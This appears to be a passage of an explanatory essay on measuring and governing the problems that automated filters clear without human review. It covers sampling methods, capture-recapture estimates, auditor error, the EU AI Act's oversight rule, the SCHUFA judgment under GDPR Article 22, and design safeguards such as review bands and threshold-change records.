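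Courts don't always require these figures. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which LinkedIn used 25 keyword searches to narrow the documents before an AI tool judged their relevance. The judge refused to make LinkedIn skip the searches or disclose elusion estimates. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes another order in the same district, dated July 2, 2026, that required a party to produce a sample.

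### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If most misses score just below the threshold, auditors can find more of them by concentrating on cases in that range. Banks do this in below-the-line testing, where analysts investigate transactions that almost triggered an alert. If the sample contains many real problems, the bank has a reason to lower the threshold.

To estimate the total number of misses, auditors divide the cleared cases into bands by score and weight each band by its size. If band $b$ contains $N_b$ cases, and a random sample of $n_b$ contains $k_b$ real problems, then

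$$\text{misses} \approx \sum_b N_b \times \frac{k_b}{n_b}.$$

Suppose 40 of the 50 misses in the worked example are among the 40,000 cleared cases closest to the threshold. A sample of 2,500 from that band should contain two or three of them. Each sampled case represents 16 in the band, so the estimate will usually be fairly close to 40. Another 500 cases from the remaining 919,090 will almost certainly contain none of the other ten misses.

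The auditors now have a better estimate of the near misses but a weaker guarantee about the total. If they find no misses in 500 cases from the lower band, that band could still contain up to about 5,500, compared with 959 overall when they spread all 3,000 cases evenly. If they skip the lower band, they can't detect problems that the software scores very low, such as a new kind of fraud.

Tang and colleagues found that this method gave only small gains. In simulations, it reduced the typical error by about 4% even when the risk score predicted the misses well. They also tested it on an algorithm that detects when breast cancer has returned. Because they had reviewed every patient's chart, they knew the algorithm found 63% of recurrences within three years. With 125 cleared charts per sample, 95% of the estimates of that figure fell between about 45% and 87%. Choosing charts by risk score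 wasn't consistently better than choosing them at random.

Auditors can look for confident errors using information other than the score. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends reading every record where a separate data field conflicts with the AI's label, along with a random sample of the rest. For example, an auditor could check the records of patients the software labelled healthy who later received a cancer drug. The random sample is necessary because some errors produce no such conflict.

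### Known test cases

Instead of searching for rare problems, an auditor can put known ones through the filter. If the filter flags 190 of 200, its sensitivity on those cases is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 98%. This estimate is far more precise than one from reading 27,000 cleared cases. Threat image projection uses a similar method to test airport screeners rather than a filter.

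The weakness is in the choice of cases. If real problems come in several kinds, and kind $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of them and has sensitivity $s_j$, then overall sensitivity is

$$s = \sum_j w_j s_j.$$

Test cases can measure $s_j$ only for the kinds of problem that someone thought to include, and they don't show how common each kind is. Suppose a tenth of real problems belong to a new kind that the filter never flags, and the filter catches 95% of the rest. Its sensitivity is 85.5%, but a test containing only familiar problems would measure it as 95%.

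Problems the filter caught in the past make particularly poor test cases, because they leave out the kinds it tends to miss. A test set can also leave out cases that are hard to obtain. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* tested AI screening on only 27% of the full collection of papers, mainly because the researchers needed freely available text. They then tested it on 1,004 papers that were not freely available and found broadly similar performance, which makes the original test more credible.

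Testers can also alter known problems, for instance by rewording them or adding spelling mistakes, and count how often an altered version gets through. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to calculate an upper bound on that rate, but the bound applies only to the kinds of alteration the testers chose in advance. They also warn that developers who use the misses from an audit to improve a filter need new cases to measure the improved version, since it may do well on the old ones simply because those errors were fixed.

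### Comparing two ways of finding problems

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many problems nobody has found. If one route finds $n_1$ real problems, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

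$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

In the worked example, reviewers confirm 855 of the problems that the filter flags. Suppose customer complaints independently reveal 200 problems, 171 of which the reviewers had already found. This gives an estimated total of $855 \times 200 / 171 = 1{,}000$ problems, so the filter and reviewers together missed about 145. The method works even if complaints reveal only a small share of all problems, as long as that share is the same for problems the reviewers found and for those they missed.

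Often it isn't the same. If both routes tend to find obvious problems, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. An overlap of 190, for example, gives an estimate of 900 problems, 45 of them missed. If the routes tend to find different problems, the estimated total will be too high. An overlap of 114 gives an estimate of 1,500 problems.

AITIC, the Spanish mammography trial, shows the more common difficulty, which is that two methods tend to miss the same cases. Standard reading found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228, including 174 that standard reading also found. The formula gives a total of about 259 cancers. The two strategies together found 252, so by this estimate both missed only about seven. The real number is probably higher, because both strategies used the same images and are likely to miss the same hard-to-see cancers.

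Content moderation can produce the opposite error. Users can't report a post that software blocked before it appeared, so user reports will have little overlap with automated removals. A platform that applied the formula to all its removals would overestimate the number of harmful posts. It could avoid this by comparing user reports only with posts that the software flagged after they went live.

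*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimator to decide when lawyers or researchers can stop looking for relevant documents. Such estimators don't directly suit software that keeps choosing the documents it rates most relevant, so the paper introduces a new sampling method. In simulations, a cautious version of the stopping rule found about as many relevant documents as earlier methods while saving more work.

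Following citations can also recover some of the misses. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a literature review, estimated that its screening rule discarded 77 eligible papers, or 6.2% of those in the pool, that could be recovered only this way.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some misses become known later, as interval cancers do in breast screening. Waiting for them requires no extra reading, but it can take years, and the software may have changed by then. Some people are also lost to follow-up. In the breast cancer data used by Tang and colleagues, there was enough information to tell whether the cancer had returned within three years for 2,503 patients, but within five years for only 1,649.

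If the people who drop out differ from the rest, the outcome data will be biased too. And some outcomes can't be observed, such as how well a rejected job applicant would have done.

### Mistakes by the people who check

All these methods need someone to decide which cases are real problems. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on that person. It reanalyzes a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert had judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. By that standard, a generative AI tool had 88% recall, while an older machine-learning system combined with junior lawyers had 64%.

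The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, which limited the recall of any system that needed their approval. When Cormack and Grossman counted everything each system selected, regardless of the lawyers' decisions, the older system's recall was 97%, though it selected about three-quarters of the collection. When documents from both systems needed the lawyers' approval, the AI tool's recall was 59.5%. The expert may also have been wrong about some documents. In other studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, when the same expert judged the same documents twice, only 60% to 81% of the documents marked relevant at least once were marked relevant both times.

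If auditors overlook real problems, an elusion test makes the filter look better than it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the upper bound by the smallest share of real problems that the auditors can be relied on to catch. In the worked example, if auditors catch only 66% of real problems, a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 1,450 misses instead of 959, and sensitivity could be as low as 40%.

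False alarms by auditors can distort the estimate of missed problems even more when problems are rare. A sample of 27,000 cleared cases should contain one or two real problems. If auditors wrongly label one harmless case in 1,000 as a problem, they will report about 28 problems, and the filter will appear to miss half of all problems. A second, independent check of those 28 cases would remove most of this error with very little work.

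## Who sets the filter and who answers for it

Several people's decisions determine what a reviewer sees, and the reviewer usually makes none of them. Practice varies, but the usual division is roughly this:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What the reviewer is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the software monitors | Senior managers or a compliance department | Which kinds of case arrive, but not always which kinds never do |
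| What counts as a problem in training | The developer and the people who label its examples | Little, unless the developer documents it |
| Where the threshold sits | The developer sets a default, which the organization using the software may change | That a threshold exists, but often not how many problems fall below it |
| How many reviewers to employ | Whoever controls the budget | The staffing level, but not how many real problems go unread |
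| What happens when the queue overflows | Operations managers, or the queue software's default settings | That there is a backlog, but not always what happens to the oldest cases |

The people who make these decisions may not realize they are setting a filter. For example, a manager who cuts the number of reviewers raises the effective threshold. The UK's data protection regulator contacted more than 30 employers about AI in hiring. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the regulator found that many didn't realize their tools triggered legal duties on automated decisions.

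From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used software that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials gave applications rated riskier more scrutiny. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, recounts that the public didn't know about the software until two organizations challenged its use as discriminatory. The department replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", but agreed to stop using it before the case reached court. Almost anyone who runs a filter could offer the same defense. Anyone who offers it in the EU has to address a rule on human oversight and another on automated decisions.

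### The AI Act's oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

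Awareness of automation bias can help someone who has the evidence on screen, but it can't help a radiologist find a cancer in an image she never receives. Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation and detect "unexpected performance", which is more useful for cleared cases. A filter that starts to miss more problems is performing unexpectedly, and reviewers may be unable to tell from the flagged cases alone. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a check of the cleared cases, but it could be read to require one, especially if, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue, oversight has to work in practice.

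The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, changed the timetable. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the high-risk requirements now apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and from August 2, 2028, for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Even then, some systems will be exempt from Article 14, because a developer can conclude from its own assessment that an Annex III system poses no significant risk.

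Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. One bad decision can't prove automation bias, so an expert might have to look for signs of inattention, such as time stamps showing that reviewers rushed. Cases cleared by a filter have no such time stamps because nobody opened them. But an investigator wouldn't need to work out what a reviewer was thinking, since the filter's settings would show that no reviewer could have seen the case.

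The Act's explicit duty on automation bias falls on developers, although the organizations that use the software control workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that these organizations should share the duty. The argument is at least as strong for filters. A developer can say how many problems the software misses at each threshold, but the organization using it often chooses the threshold and hires the reviewers.

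### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered whether a score could be such a decision.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score (85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023) and described its method in general terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

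In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's position. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automatic, and a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation of the score, and the bank couldn't have given one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

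Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The prohibition applies even if no one complains.

### From a score to a filter

The Court's reasoning extends most easily to filters that reject people. Suppose a vendor scores job applications and an employer reads only the top 50. If a low score nearly always means rejection, the vendor's score plays much the same role as SCHUFA's. The employer can't defend itself by showing how carefully it read the 50 applications it did read. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, warn that a process can have adequate human input overall and still be fully automated for some people.

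Other filters make decisions in a person's favor. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorization system for visitors who don't need a visa, software approves an application if its checks find nothing, and officials examine the rest. Palmiotto argues that Article 22 also covers favorable decisions because, unlike a parallel rule for law enforcement, it isn't limited to "adverse" effects.

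By that argument, reporting a mammogram as normal without a human reading could be an automated decision. It is less clear whether the decision has a significant effect, since a correct all-clear may change little but a wrong one can delay cancer treatment. Binns and Veale ask whether the law should count possible effects or only those that occur. If only effects that occur count, Article 22 protects only the women whose cancers the software missed, and nobody can identify them when the software clears their images. Counting possible effects would protect them in time, but would bring every cleared mammogram under Article 22. Because these are health data, a screening program would then need explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

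Article 22 offers much less protection when a miss harms someone other than the person the decision was about. If a bank's software clears a money launderer's payment, the launderer has no reason to contest the decision, and the victims of the underlying crime can't use Article 22 to contest it because it wasn't about them.

Palmiotto considers SCHUFA an easy case because the evidence showed that the bank used almost no discretion. Queues are harder to classify. As Verfassungsblog points out, the judgment makes a score's legal status depend on how its user treats it. A case ranked 300th may be read by a person on a quiet day but not on a busy one, so its score may be decisive only on the busy day. Yet the GDPR requires organizations to tell people about automated decisions when they collect the data, before anyone knows how long the queue will be.

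An earlier Dutch case left a similar question open. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), a court found that a report naming someone as a fraud risk significantly affected that person, but it didn't decide whether the report was an automated decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that even an organization that follows the AI Act's oversight rules may be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. They reason that the test in the SCHUFA judgment is how far the outcome depends on the software, not who is formally responsible.

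The law may also become more permissive. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most solely automated decisions by default, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). People can still contest them and ask for human intervention. The European Commission has proposed replacing the prohibition in Article 22 with a looser rule, but the digital-rights group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among member states left the change out.

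### Whether to blame the operator

A radiologist might miss a cancer that is visible on her screen but that the software didn't mark. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a person who relies on the lack of an alert without checking accessible evidence can be negligent. In high-stakes work, they say, this can be a moral failure, because the person's role includes a duty to take care.

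Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to relying on human oversight as a safeguard. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on people doing things that most research suggests they can't do reliably. Such policies can give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before using it.

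The disagreement is partly about what a reasonable operator can do. If most trained people would have missed the same cancer, the miss is poor evidence that this radiologist was careless. But in the life-support simulation, students who had experienced the aid's misses in training were much less likely to overlook its next miss. Operators with that training have less excuse for overlooking a miss, and employers that didn't provide it have less right to blame them.

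The two positions largely agree about filters. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude evidence that an operator can't practically reach because of the system's design or an unreasonable workload, so by their standard a reviewer isn't negligent for missing a case that the filter withheld.

Responsibility for a withheld case should fall mainly on whoever chose the threshold and staffing, unless the reviewer had the authority to change the threshold. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter includes adjusting a system's risk settings in his basic description of human oversight. The developer should answer for weaknesses it knew about and didn't disclose.

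### Five design choices

The earlier example gives a rough idea of what different safeguards would require. The filter clears 959,090 of a million cases, including 50 real problems. Suppose again that 40 of those problems are among the 40,000 cleared cases closest to the threshold, and that reviewers catch 90% of the problems they see.

| Design choice | Extra reviews | Cleared problems it would catch |
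|---|---|---|
| Send a middle band of scores to people | 40,000 | About 36 |
| Send a random 1% of cleared cases to people | About 9,600 | Usually none or one |
| Let staff search the cleared cases | Depends on how much they search | Depends on whether they know what to look for |
| Let affected people appeal | One for each appeal | Only those that someone affected knows about |
| Sign and date every threshold change | None | None directly |

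The middle band catches the most problems, but it nearly doubles what reviewers have to read. If the extra work reduces their catch rate from 90% to below about 86%, they will find fewer problems overall than before. The evidence for sending uncertain cases to people is mixed. In the test on river temperatures, doing so raised or lowered accuracy depending on how good the simulated expert was. A middle band also misses problems that the software scores very low.

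Checking a random share takes a lot of work for each problem found, and a small sample can't measure a low miss rate precisely. Random sampling is better at detecting a serious breakdown. If a software update caused the filter to clear 500 problems instead of 50, a 1% sample would contain about five of them. Courts have accepted random samples as a check on document filters, which supports using them for measurement but doesn't show that they reduce misses.

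Being able to search cleared cases is most useful after someone discovers a new kind of problem, because staff can then look for similar cases. Without such a lead, staff would need about 16,000 hours to read all the cleared cases at a minute each. The capsule endoscopy study gives weak evidence that access alone changes little. Keeping cleared cases also reduces people's privacy, and the GDPR limits how long organizations can store personal data. An employer might also blame reviewers for missing cases because they could have searched for them, even if they had no realistic chance of finding them.

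Appeals work best when the filter turns someone down, because a rejected job applicant knows the outcome. A woman wrongly given the all-clear has no reason to appeal. Appeals also favor people who have the time and knowledge to make them, and a person has to read them. In the Instagram impersonation case, a user's appeal to Meta didn't lead to a human review.

A signed record of each threshold change should give the reason, the expected number of additional misses and a date when the old setting returns unless someone renews the change. Industrial plants already keep similar records for alarms. This adds paperwork and some delay, which could matter if a threshold needs an urgent change. The record should also cover staffing cuts and new queue rules, since these can change the effective threshold even if the software stays the same.

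The Guam crash is a single case, but it suggests that such records are useful but not enough on their own. An expiry date would have forced the FAA to reconsider its temporary change to the altitude warnings. But the agency's evaluators had noticed the change and let it stand, so a named person must also have the duty and authority to act on the record.
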